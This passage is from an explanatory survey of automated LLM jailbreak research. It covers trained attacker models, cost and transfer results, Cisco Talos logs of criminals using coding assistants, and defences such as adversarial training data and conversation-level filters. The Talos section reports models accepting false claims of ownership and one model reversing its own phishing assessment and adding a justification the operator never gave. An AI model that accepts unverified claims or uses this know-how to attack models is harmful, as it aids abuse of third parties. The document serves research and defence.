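Training SEMA-Auto took around two hours on eight B200s, which are high-end Nvidia processors. That is about 16 processor-hours, a small amount by the standards of AI research. This figure excludes the cost of using GPT-4.1, a commercial model that scored the replies during training. Feng and colleagues give the two-hour figure for their ordinary runs. They give no separate time or price for the runs against GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Astra, which had to reach those models over the internet.

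Once trained, the attacker was fast. Feng and colleagues timed several attacks on the 159 HarmBench requests, with GPT-oss-120B running on the same two processors each time. Dividing the running time by the number of successes gives a rough price in time:

| Attack | Total time | Success rate | Time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA-Auto | 31 minutes | 80.5% | 14 seconds |
| TRACE | 1.2 hours | 54.1% | 50 seconds |
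| SEMA | 1.8 hours | 61.6% | 66 seconds |
| X-Teaming | 38 minutes | 17.0% | 84 seconds |
| Crescendo | 2.1 hours | 47.2% | 101 seconds |
| GOAT | 58 minutes | 1.3% | 29 minutes |

The times in the table exclude training and final judging. The automated attackers also handled up to 100 requests at once, so a single conversation takes longer than the listed time. Even so, the times are far shorter than the half hour that human red-teamers in Li and colleagues' 2024 study could spend on a single request. The humans attacked different models, so the comparison doesn't show which group is better at jailbreaking, but the automated attackers can almost certainly cover more requests in a day.

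An attacker can also avoid training a model. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) used a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, to improve an attack. The agent edits a program that writes jailbreak prompts. The system then runs the program for five minutes, and three judge models vote on each reply. The agent reads the results, works out what might have gone wrong and edits the program again. The system keeps a change only if it improves a score based 60% on success rate and 40% on variety and coverage.

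Letting the agent rewrite the program seems to have helped. Against GPT-4.1, the average success rate over the last 13 of 30 rounds was 46% when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add descriptions of new techniques, and 79% when it could change anything. This comparison covers only one target, so the result may not fully extend to harder ones.

The AutoRISE project cost $115.85 in model fees and took about 15.4 hours. It found 579 jailbreaks against four moderately resistant models for $41.07, or about 7 cents each, and 258 against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini for $74.78, or about 29 cents each. In both cases, more than half of the money went to judging from the replies whether the attacks had worked.

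These prices are lower than what an attacker would pay for a particular answer, because AutoRISE could write its own requests within eight broad subjects, such as weapons or privacy, and concentrate on whatever worked. The jailbreaks were also unreliable. When Gautam and colleagues sent individual prompts again, the prompts worked about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. The best 200 prompts from the harder search succeeded only 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, though none of the eight existing collections in the comparison exceeded 1.4%.

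AutoRISE also provides evidence on whether models invent strategies. Two techniques produced 97% of the jailbreaks in its harder search. Both were already public, although Gautam and colleagues describe them as the agent's inventions. Hughes and colleagues had used one in 2024 and had cited a paper about the other. The agent's instructions also included a list of attack techniques and hints for dealing with frontier models. The agent may have worked out for itself when and how to use the techniques, which is valuable, but this is again better evidence that models select and combine strategies than that they invent them.

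### What real attackers did

Criminals seem to need few of these techniques. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security-research arm, published an analysis of prompt logs from the computers of attackers who had used AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Mascellino, Talos found no sophisticated encoding or evasion and concluded that the models' safeguards had provided little protection.

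Apart from splitting a task across sessions, operators most often claimed to own the system they were attacking. Others described their work as a security competition or a bug bounty, in which a company pays people to report flaws. The models often accepted such claims without checking them. In one case, a model first described a bulk-mail operation as close to phishing, then reversed that assessment when the operator said the recipients were his own users, and added a justification he hadn't offered.

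These are the simplest kind of disguised request. They work because honest security testers make the same requests in the same words, and a model usually can't tell whether a claim of permission is true. The same approach might fail with requests for instructions to make a weapon, which have fewer innocent explanations. The logs also come only from attackers whose records Talos recovered, and more careful attackers may work differently. The logs are still useful because they include cases where an attacker needs only a plausible lie. Laboratory studies miss these cases because they use requests that models usually refuse.

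Automation helped some of these criminals scale up. The operators of Hephaestus, a hacking toolkit that could run campaigns unattended, divided the work among more than a dozen AI agents with different roles. No agent had the full objective, and no single task looked like a complete attack. But people designed this division of labour, so it is closer to a handwritten plan than to an attacker model that generates its own strategy.

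Judging from the logs, getting an answer also often seems easier than using it. Talos found that results depended largely on the attackers' existing skill. Novices produced working projects but couldn't improve them, while skilled operators built impressive systems. Inexperienced operators can still do harm, and one used a model to take control of nearly 2,000 Android televisions for attacks that flood websites with traffic. But an automated jailbreak replaces only the skill of persuading the model, and a person still has to know what to ask for and what to do with the answer.

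### Bans, rate limits and refusing attackers

Laboratory success rates don't include the chance that a company closes the attacker's account. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure leads to a ban with probability $c$. The chance of a success before the ban is

$$\frac{p}{p + c(1-p)}.$$

If each attempt has a $p = 0.1$ chance of success and there are no bans, an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed eventually. If each failed attempt also carries a $c = 0.1$ chance of a ban, the chance of success falls to 53%, even with no other limit on attempts. An attacker who can open new accounts would need about two on average, so the value of a ban depends on how hard it is to get another account. Bans reduce success most for methods with a low $p$. With $p = 0.01$ and the same risk of a ban, the chance of success is only 9%.

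Rate limits have a similar effect. If a company allowed one message a minute, sending 10,000 random variations of a request would take about a week, while ten SEMA-Auto conversations of at most ten turns each would take less than two hours. Limits strict enough to stop SEMA-Auto would also block many ordinary customers.

Training an attacker model against a commercial model is easier to detect. With SEMA-Auto's published settings, a full reinforcement learning run involves about 34,000 conversations with the target, all seeking forbidden answers. A company monitoring for abuse would have many chances to notice them before the attacker model was ready to use.

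An attacker model may also refuse to carry out the attack. In Hagendorff and colleagues' conversations, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had achieved a jailbreak and stopped on ethical grounds. Qwen3 235B often revealed its tactics to the target, or became confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. An attacker can avoid refusals by using a model with its safety training removed, as Panfilov and colleagues did.

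But a model without refusals can also answer the forbidden request itself. One operator in the Talos logs switched from a model that refused to an uncensored one, which completed the task. Jailbreaking is worthwhile only when the target can do something that freely available models can't. Those more capable targets are also the hardest to jailbreak for an attacker model without special training.

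## What carries over from one target model to another

Practising on a commercial model costs money and may get the attacker's account closed. The attacker can instead develop the attack on a model that nobody is monitoring, such as one with downloadable weights, and then use it on the commercial one. This works only if the attack *transfers*, meaning that it succeeds against a model, request or defence other than those the attacker developed it on.

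An attacker can reuse four different things:

| What the attacker reuses | What stays the same | What can adapt to the new target |
|---|---|---|
| A finished message | Every word | Nothing |
| A recorded conversation | The attacker's messages, and sometimes the old replies | At most the target's replies |
| A strategy description | The general approach | Wording, order and pace |
| A trained attacker | The attacker's weights | Every message it writes |

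A finished message that asks for a pancake recipe can't be reused to get a waffle recipe unless it is a template with a slot for the request. A strategy or a trained attacker can be reused for a new request without changes. An attacker may also face a familiar model with a new defence, but most experiments change only the model.

Some researchers measure transfer by taking only the attacks that worked on the source model and reporting how many also work on the new one. Others run the attack on every request. Suppose an attack works on 20 of 100 requests against the source model, and 18 of those 20 attacks also work on the new one. The first method gives a transfer rate of 90%, although the attacker has answers from the new model to only 18 of the 100 requests.

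A transfer rate means little without knowing how often the target model answers the same requests with no attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack hidden in an image and developed on a model with seven billion parameters. The attack succeeded on 26% of requests against GPT-5, but GPT-5 answered 24% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered fewer requests with the attack (20%) than without it (30%).

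### Replaying a conversation

A finished message is a fixed input, because the new target receives exactly what the old one did. This isn't true of a recorded conversation. If the attacker sends the recorded messages $q_1, \dots, q_T$ to a new model $M'$, the replies are

$$r'_t = M'(q_t \mid H'_{t-1}),$$

where $H'_{t-1}$ contains the new model's own earlier replies. Only the first message arrives in the same context as before.

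Suppose the attacker's first recorded message asked what eggs do in a batter, the old target mentioned crêpes in its reply, and the second message asked how much milk "those crêpes" need. If the new target never mentions crêpes, the second message refers to nothing. By the fourth message, the replies may have little to do with the questions. If the new target refuses, the next recorded message will still read as if the target had answered.

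An attacker who can edit the conversation history can send a new target the old target's replies along with the attack messages, as if the new target had written them. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) did this with the multi-turn attacks in *Jailbreak Distillation*, which builds safety tests from existing attacks. They moved conversations from one of these attacks between four small models and found no notable gap in results between the original target and the others. Using another model's replies therefore did little to weaken the attack, at least among small models. The test didn't measure how well the same messages would work if the new target wrote its own replies.

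A static attacker's messages should be easier to replay on another model because they don't depend on the target's replies. For SEMA, Feng and colleagues sent plans that had worked on one model to another. Of the AdvBench plans that worked on Qwen2.5-3B, 85.1% also worked on Llama-3.1-8B and 92.6% on GPT-4.1 mini. On HarmBench, the figures were 78.0% and 88.6%. These rates are high, but they exclude plans that failed on the source model, and neither target is hard to jailbreak.

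The direction of transfer matters too. *ICON* (2026), which describes another multi-turn attack, reports that 95.9% of the prompts that had worked on Claude 4.5 also worked on GPT-4o, while 67.9% of those that had worked on GPT-4o also worked on Qwen-max. Prompts that get past a well-defended model may work on a less defended one simply because they have already passed a harder test.

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found the same asymmetry among open models. Conversations developed on stronger models often worked on smaller ones, but those that worked on weak models didn't reliably work on the largest. The researchers also took 40 conversations developed on an open model and replayed them against GPT-5. Of these, 28 succeeded at the lower of two scoring thresholds and seven at the stricter one, so GPT-5 often gave a partial answer but seldom a full one.

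### Trained attackers on unfamiliar models

A trained attacker writes new messages for every target, so it can't be caught out by an unexpected reply in the way a recording can. But its habits come from the model it practised on. Feng and colleagues trained several attackers only against Llama-3.1-8B and then tested them on other models. These are the success rates in percent on HarmBench, with one attempt per request and the HarmBench classifier as judge:

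| Target model | SEMA | TROJail | TRACE | SEMA-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 73.0 | 61.6 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.4 | 74.2 | 94.3 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.5 | 34.6 | 79.9 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 20.8 | 57.9 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.4 | 10.7 | 30.2 | 66.7 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 7.5 | 5.7 | 19.5 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

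SEMA-Auto did better on GPT-4o than on the model it had trained against, and it still succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash two times out of three. On three of the four hardened models in the study, no attacker's success rate exceeded 19.5%. The researchers published no such result for the fourth, GPT-6 Astra. SEMA-Auto did far better on the other three after counter-training, so an attacker of its size can score higher than it did here.

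The difficulty of attacking these three models can't fully explain SEMA-Auto's weaker results on them. Crescendo, which involves no training, beat SEMA-Auto on all three by 1.9 to 37.1 points, although it had lost by a wide margin on all five easier models. Crescendo wrote its messages with GPT-4o, a far stronger model than SEMA-Auto's, and had an in-loop judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Still, much of what SEMA-Auto had learned from Llama-3.1-8B was apparently of little use against these models.

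Training against a different model might have helped. He and colleagues trained TRACE separately against three open models and found that its success against other models depended heavily on which one they had used. Transfer was better when they trained it against a model with stronger safety training or a mixture of models. They suggest that an attacker trained against a weak model learns too narrow a view of where refusals begin.

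*TROJail* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Attackers trained on the two more robust models had average success rates of 82.2% and 84.6% on unfamiliar models, while those trained on the two easier models averaged 72.9% and 55.9%. Part of this gap arises because each average leaves out the model used in training, so an attacker trained on a robust model is tested on one robust model and two easier ones, while an attacker trained on an easier model is tested on two robust models and one easier one. If all the attackers were equally good, succeeding 60% of the time on either robust model and 90% on either easier one, the first group would average 80% and the second 70%. This effect wouldn't account for a figure as low as 55.9%, though.

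The *MJ* attacker also transferred well after training against GPT-oss-20B, a small model that resists attacks fairly well. It averaged about 98% success on both GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That figure allows three attempts per request and counts a success on any reply, so it is much more lenient than the figures in the table. Neither target is one of the hardened models.

### Trained attackers on new requests

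SEMA-Auto was trained on AdvBench requests, so its HarmBench results also test how well it handles requests from a different list. Its average success rate on the five easier models fell by only 0.4 points, from 82.6% on AdvBench to 82.2% on HarmBench, while SEMA's fell by 7.1 points. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence of strong generalization.

But they used different judges for the two lists. The strict GPT-4o mini judge scored the familiar AdvBench requests, and the more lenient HarmBench classifier scored the unfamiliar ones, which hides much of the loss. Their full results include both judges on both lists, so it is possible to recalculate the losses with one judge throughout. X-Teaming had no training on either list and serves as a comparison:

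| Judge for both lists | SEMA-Auto's loss | SEMA's loss | X-Teaming's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 8.8 points | 16.2 points | 2.5 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 28.6 points | 30.6 points | 13.7 points |

SEMA-Auto still loses less than SEMA, but under the strict judge the difference is only two points and both losses are large. X-Teaming's loss suggests that HarmBench is also the harder list, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the trained attackers' losses.

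SEMA-Auto trained on 416 of the 520 AdvBench requests, and the researchers scored it separately on the other 104. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, its success rate was 82.7% on the requests it had seen and 82.1% on those it hadn't. With the HarmBench classifier as the judge, it did slightly better on the new requests. SEMA-Auto had evidently not memorized individual requests. It handles new requests well when they resemble the ones it trained on, but less well when they ask for different kinds of things.

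### Why similar models fall for the same messages

An explanation of transfer should predict which attacks will carry over and to which models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) made the largest attempt to do this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 forbidden requests, producing 10,329 messages, and sent each one ten times to 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

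For a message $\tilde p$, written to make request $p$, the *strength* on a model is the average score of the ten replies, and *success* depends on the highest:

$$\mu(\tilde p) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} J(p, r_j), \qquad \delta(\tilde p) = \max_j J(p, r_j).$$

They then measured how similar each pair of models was, using 10,000 harmless prompts. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and the researchers found the 100 prompts whose representations lay closest to it. If one model places a question about pancakes near questions about waffles and omelettes, and another model does the same, the two agree about that prompt. Writing $G$ and $G'$ for the complete sets of neighbour links in the two models, the similarity is the share of all links that both have:

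$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}.$$

With 20 models, there are $20 \times 19 = 380$ ordered pairs of source and target. For each pair, Angell and colleagues calculated how well a message's strength on the source separated the messages that succeeded on the target from those that failed. A result of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicted success on the target no better than chance, and 1 means that every message that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than every message that failed. They then averaged the results for the two directions between each pair of models.

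A jailbreak's strength predicted its success on another model better when the two models were more similar. No very similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

To test whether similarity causes transfer, the researchers trained three models to imitate another model's answers to harmless instructions. They included some of each imitator's own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. The imitators' representations became more like those of the models they copied, with similarity rising from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair. Messages that worked well on an imitator also became more successful on the model it had copied, even though the imitator had never seen that model answer a forbidden request. This is much better evidence of causation than a correlation. But imitation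 also changes a model's style and habits, and transfer didn't rise exactly in step with similarity, so similarity may not be the only cause.

The main measure shows how well strength on the source ranks the messages, but it doesn't predict how many will work on the target, a limitation that matters for hardened targets. If only two of the 10,329 messages worked on a target, it would still get a perfect score if those two had been the strongest on the source. The study also covers only single messages, with no attacker reading replies. Its similarity measure requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers could apply it to GPT-oss-120B but not to GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

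Strength on the source model seems to be a useful guide to transfer unless the attacker achieved it by tuning the message to that model, in which case greater strength may even be a bad sign. *JailBound* (2026) compares two sets of prompts developed on Qwen2.5-14B. The set optimized most aggressively for that model transferred less well than one chosen by a measure of sensitivity, with rates of 34.1% and 48.3% on Llama-3.1-8B, for example. This is compatible with Angell and colleagues' main result, because their 10,329 messages came from a fixed collection that no one had tuned to a particular source model.

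### Changing the input and changing the internals

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why text jailbreaks had transferred between language models while two research groups had been unable to transfer image jailbreaks between models that read both images and text. It argues that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representations usually don't.

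Their mathematical example has two models that always give the same output. The first turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ and calculates

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x).$$

Suppose one model uses the representation $\phi(x)$ and the weights $w$, and a second uses $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two models give identical outputs because the changes cancel, so any change to the input affects both equally. But if an attacker adds $\delta$ directly to the representation, the first model's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$, which can be completely different.

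If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, an attack that is ideal for the first model has an effect on the second that is, on average, about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as large. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%, and the effect is equally likely to be in the right or wrong direction.

The researchers then tested the idea on real models. In ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, small changes to the picture transferred between models, but changes to the internal layers mostly didn't. For language models, they optimized a *soft prompt*, a series of numbers fed directly into the model in place of words, and found that it rarely worked on other models with representations of the same size. They didn't run a matching text attack on those models, relying instead on Zou and colleagues' 2023 results. They also developed text attacks on pairs of image-and-text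 models and tried each attack on 14 others. The success rate for a single attack ranged from 0% to 100%, and seemed higher on models built from the same underlying language model.

The study included no conversations. More importantly, every attack in the table of reusable attacks reaches the target as text. The theory explains why text attacks can transfer, but it gives no reason to expect a strategy to transfer better than a finished message, since both are attacks on the input. The range from 0% to 100% also shows that being an input attack is little guarantee of transfer.

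The two studies define similarity differently, which is why they seem to disagree about whether models need similar representations for attacks to transfer. Rotating all of a model's representations leaves every prompt's nearest neighbours unchanged, so two models that differ only by a rotation would be perfectly similar by Angell and colleagues' measure. Gupta and colleagues show that an internal attack would still fail to transfer between them. Text attacks need models that organize inputs in similar ways, and internal attacks also need the numerical values of the representations to correspond.

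### Choosing messages that work on several models

An attacker can improve transfer without knowing why it happens, by testing messages on several models and keeping those that work on most of them. In Jailbreak Distillation, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues ran existing attacks on four small open models to produce a large pool of messages for the 200 standard HarmBench requests. They tried every message on all four, kept the 500 that worked on the most models, and tested those on ten other models.

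The chosen messages succeeded 81.8% of the time on the new models, compared with 53.1% for 500 random messages from the same pool. Multi-turn attacks, which included the original replies, succeeded 78.1% of the time with the best selection and 46.0% with a random one. The improvement came entirely from selection, since the researchers didn't rewrite anything.

Some of that improvement came from selecting easier requests. The 500 best single messages covered only 77.5% of the 200 requests. On an average new model, they got at least one answer to 66.9% of all the requests, almost the same as the 66.7% for the random set. A second selection method took the best message for each request, then filled the remaining places with the most successful messages overall. Its messages succeeded nearly as often, at 80.3%, so easier requests don't explain all of the improvement. This method also raised the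 share of requests that got at least one answer, to 81.0%.

Including models from the target's family in the selection stage helped surprisingly little. When the researchers removed both Llama models from that stage, success against Llama-3.1-70B fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%. Removing the Gemma model lowered success against a larger Gemma model from 90.2% to 88.6%. Perhaps messages that work on three or four unrelated models exploit something most models have in common.

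The one exception was Llama3-8B-RR, a version of Llama 3 with an added defence, on which the same messages succeeded only 7.0% of the time. This contradicts the paper's statement that every new model had a success rate above 60%. The messages were chosen partly by using two Llama models, so an unfamiliar model family can't explain the failure. This is one of the few direct results here on transfer to a new defence, and it suggests that a defence can matter more than the model's family.

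### From small open models to frontier systems

In September 2026, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* introduced an interview with Matt Fredrikson, a co-founder of the AI security company Gray Swan AI. According to its summary, he described jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The summary includes no figures or model names, so the claim needs other evidence.

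The claim most likely comes from Fredrikson's own work. He and Zou co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced AdvBench and an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG uses a model's internal calculations to search for a string of odd-looking text to add to a request. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), which uses transfer to detect attacks, summarizes the results. Strings developed on the small models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1. GPT-4 and Claude 1 were frontier models in 2023, so the claim was true then.

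The same technique does much worse on newer models. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares attacks developed on Qwen3-8B and then tested on two commercial reasoning models from 2025. GCG succeeded on 2.0% of AdvBench requests against o4-mini and 2.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. PAIR, which writes readable messages, reached 18.7% and 27.3%, and the paper's own method reached 64.0% and 71.3%. A small open model can still be useful for developing attacks, but their success on other models depends heavily on the kind of attack.

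Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organization FAR.AI, suggests in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that attacks developed using a model's internals transfer less well than they used to because companies train their models in increasingly different ways. This explanation would fit Angell and colleagues' results, since different training should make models less similar, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

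FAR.AI also tested about 1,500 ready-made attacks, mostly combinations of public jailbreaks, on four frontier models. It looked for *universal* jailbreaks, defined as attacks that get detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the questions in a harmful subject area. It found hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at less than $300 each, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The test excluded attacks that adapt to refusals, and an attack that falls well short of 75% can still produce a dangerous answer. Even so, the models differed enough that it is misleading to talk about "frontier systems" as a group. *JailBound* reports a similar division, with prompts from its open source model transferring least to Anthropic and OpenAI models and somewhat better to Gemini.

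Taken at face value, the claim in the interview holds for the leading models of 2023 and some newer ones, but the evidence suggests that it doesn't hold for the best-defended models of 2026. SEMA-Auto's results without counter-training are especially relevant because it mostly failed even though it could write new messages for each target.

### Whether strategies transfer better than wording

Many researchers expect strategies to transfer better than finished messages, because exact wording suits the model on which the attacker developed it, while a strategy exploits a weakness that many models share. It is also harder to train a model to refuse an idea than to refuse a familiar phrase, and an attacker model can always reword the idea for the next target. These claims are all plausible, but some have much better support than others.

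Wording can transfer very well to new models if the attacker chooses it using several models instead of one. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, fixed messages chosen this way succeeded about 80% of the time on new models. GCG's odd-looking strings, however, are tied to one model, and *JailBound* suggests that heavily optimized prompts in general can be too.

Models share the weaknesses that strategies exploit. Zhang and colleagues chose the parts of CrescendoX using GPT-4o alone, yet the attack beat both of its source attacks on 19 of 21 models. Crescendo's results on the hardened models are also consistent with this. However, the CoFiBreak experiments showed that the best strategy often differs between models.

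The transfer of finished messages is often mistaken for evidence that the underlying strategies carry over. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) found that messages from two attacks, PAP and ReNeLLM, transferred well, and suggests that they contain strategies that don't depend on the model. *ICON* similarly credits its high transfer rates to a shared tendency of models to trust authority. In both cases, the researchers moved the complete text, so its success could equally be due to the wording. Several attacks in the *SoK* experiments also did better on the new target than on the source, probably because the targets were weaker models.

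Developers can block wording more easily than strategies. Llama 3's resistance to a well-known template supports this. But Claude v1.3 resisted role play in general, so developers can sometimes block a whole strategy. This is hard to do without also refusing innocent requests, since honest users write stories and ask for role play too.

An attacker model can rewrite the strategy for each target, but the strategy's usefulness depends on how well that model turns it into messages. ASTRA's strategies, with examples attached, still worked for a smaller attacker model, but weaker models sometimes failed to carry out GOAT's strategies.

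Most comparisons also favor strategies unfairly, because an attacker with a strategy can read the new target's replies, rewrite the message and try again, while a finished message stays fixed. If the strategy succeeds more often, the extra attempts may be the reason. The claim that strategies transfer better is therefore reasonable but unproven. It is harder to assess for trained attackers, because their weights encode strategies together with timing learned from one target, and that timing may be what fails on another.

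### A fair comparison of the four

The experiment that could settle this would start with one set of attacks and pass them on in all four forms. Researchers would train an attacker against one open model and record its conversations about a list of forbidden requests. They would then prepare:

- a single message that combines the attacker's messages from each conversation;
- the recorded conversation, once with the old replies and once without them;
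- a description of its strategy, for an untrained copy of the attacker to carry out;
- the trained attacker itself.

The researchers would test each form on the same new targets, including a model similar to the source, a dissimilar one, a hardened one, and the source model with an added defence. Every form would use the same total number of messages to the target, and a single judge not used in training would score all the replies. The researchers would include conversations that had failed on the source, so that the sample was not limited to successes.

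Researchers would need three comparisons to interpret the results. Sending plain requests would show how often the target answers without any attack. Running an untrained attacker without a strategy description would show how much the description adds. Repeating every form of the attack on the original model would show how much of the success disappears by chance.

If the strategy description beat both the combined message under the same message limit and the untrained attacker without a strategy, that would be good evidence that the idea transfers better than the wording. If the trained attacker did best on the similar model but worse than the description on the hardened one, its training had probably fitted it too closely to the source model. A second round with new requests could include only the description and the trained attacker, because a finished message or a recorded conversation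 would first have to be turned into a template.

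## How defenders use and resist generated attacks

An attacker model that gets thousands of forbidden answers also produces thousands of conversations in which the target should have refused. Developers can train a model on these examples or use them to build filters, but either defence may work only against the attack that produced those conversations.

### Turning attacks into training data

Two multi-turn safety datasets come from attacks: SafeMTData from ActorAttack, and XGuard-Train from X-Teaming. Rahman and colleagues, who developed X-Teaming, describe XGuard-Train as 20 times larger than SafeMTData. They took 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories and used X-Teaming to generate 30,000 conversations about them, averaging about five turns each. Where an attack had succeeded, they replaced the harmful reply with a refusal. Each of these conversations includes the whole approach,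 even the harmless opening, so a model trained on them learns to refuse at the point where the original target complied.

To compare the two collections, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions alone, then on a mixture with either SafeMTData or 14,000 of the XGuard-Train conversations. They give two sets of results for X-Teaming, and attribute the higher one to its largest budget, with 50 plans and ten turns. These are the attack success rates in percent:

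| Safety data | X-Teaming | X-Teaming, largest budget | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 80.5 | not given | 44.0 |
| SafeMTData | 49.1 | 93.7 | 8.9 |
| XGuard-Train | 22.6 | 52.2 | 18.9 |

Each collection worked best against the attack that produced it. Both also helped against the other attack, but much of that gain disappeared when the attack had a larger budget. XGuard-Train did better on average, but it also supplied far more conversations, so its advantage may come from quantity as well as variety.

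In a later test, XGuard-Train held up fairly well against unfamiliar attacks. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026), which describes a defence and not the attacker of the same name, tested seven multi-turn attacks on a model trained with Rahman and colleagues' method. The attacks succeeded 44.4% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% against the original Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate of X-Teaming, which the training was based on, fell from 90.8% to 58.3%. The rates for two attacks not included in the training fell further, from 74.2% to 28.3% for Crescendo and from 80.8% to 37.5% for Foot-in-the-Door.

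Safety training can also make a model less useful. The XGuard-trained model fully answered 83.3% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 93.2% for the original. In Rahman and colleagues' tests on another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 70% to 63% with XGuard-Train and to 33% with SafeMTData. The Llama model had no such loss, so the effect seems to depend on the model.

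### Training attacker and defender together

A fixed collection of attacks can't include ones that don't exist yet. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to address this by training an attacker and a defender in alternation. Each trains for ten steps against a frozen opponent, starting with the attacker.

A judge gives each reply a score, $A$, from 0 to 1 for how far it fulfils a forbidden request. The attacker's reward rises with $A$, and the defender's reward is $1 - A$. A defender with only this reward could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the researchers mix in innocent requests, for which its reward is a helpfulness score, $H$.

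The attacker and defender have to start out reasonably well matched, because an untrained attacker rarely succeeds and the defender learns little from it. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker alone first. Removing a model's refusals was not enough to make it a good attacker, since most of the uncensored models they tested performed poorly in that role.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B as the defender against attackers of two sizes. The first three rows give attack success rates in percent, and the last two give the share of innocent but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered:

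| Test | Before training | Small attacker (7B) | Larger attacker (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 |
| "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 |
| Innocent WildJailbreak requests | 99.2 | 95.6 | 88.8 |
| Innocent XSTest requests | 95.6 | 95.6 | 93.6 |

The larger attacker produced a safer defender, but that defender refused about one in nine of the innocent WildJailbreak requests. General knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed. The smallest relative improvement was on the "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which differ in style from the attacks used in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this is because the attacker had come to use only a narrow set of framings, so the defender was trained on little else. AdvGame, an earlier method of joint training, reduced the success rate of these jailbreaks to 10.3%,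 but its defender answered only 81.2% of the innocent XSTest requests.

These defenders practised only against single-message attackers, so the results are weak evidence of how well they would resist attacks spread over a conversation. In joint training, the defender can also forget how to resist earlier versions of the attacker. *CoER* (2026), which trains AI agents to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, keeps those versions in use to prevent this. Its defender earns a positive reward only when it completes the user's task safely, which removes the incentive to refuse everything.

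### Why a filter has to read the conversation

Many companies also put a filter around the model. A filter that reads one message at a time calculates a risk $f(q_t)$ for the latest message $q_t$ and blocks it if the risk is too high. This fails when no single message contains the whole request, as when harmless questions about eggs, milk and the heat of the pan add up to a pancake recipe. A conversation-level filter instead calculates $f(H_{t-1}, q_t)$, where $H_{t-1}$ is everything said before $q_t$.

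Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, argue that labels for harmful content do little to help a detector midway through an attack, when the attacker is steering the conversation but nothing harmful has appeared. They label the attacker's technique instead. They had 48 students attack a small Italian language model and annotated the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand. Their taxonomy has seven families: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals and data poisoning. They also tested GPT-5 as a detector with and without the taxonomy in its instructions, and report that the taxonomy helped.

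A detector can use a taxonomy of attack techniques to look for an attack before any harm is visible, but only if people have already described the technique. These techniques also overlap with innocent behaviour.

Miah and colleagues designed their defence to handle this overlap. Before each reply, the model lists any of 11 manipulation cues it finds in the conversation, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then writes the best innocent explanation of the user's behaviour and the best hostile one, and rates how plausible each is. Finally, it scores the conversation's risk from 1 to 5, and this score determines whether it answers fully, answers cautiously or refuses.

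The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to detect cues of an attack, using 4,000 conversations from five attacks, plus innocent conversations, some on sensitive subjects. They split each conversation into one example per turn, so the model could learn at which turn an exchange stops being acceptable. During attacks, it found at least one cue in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns.

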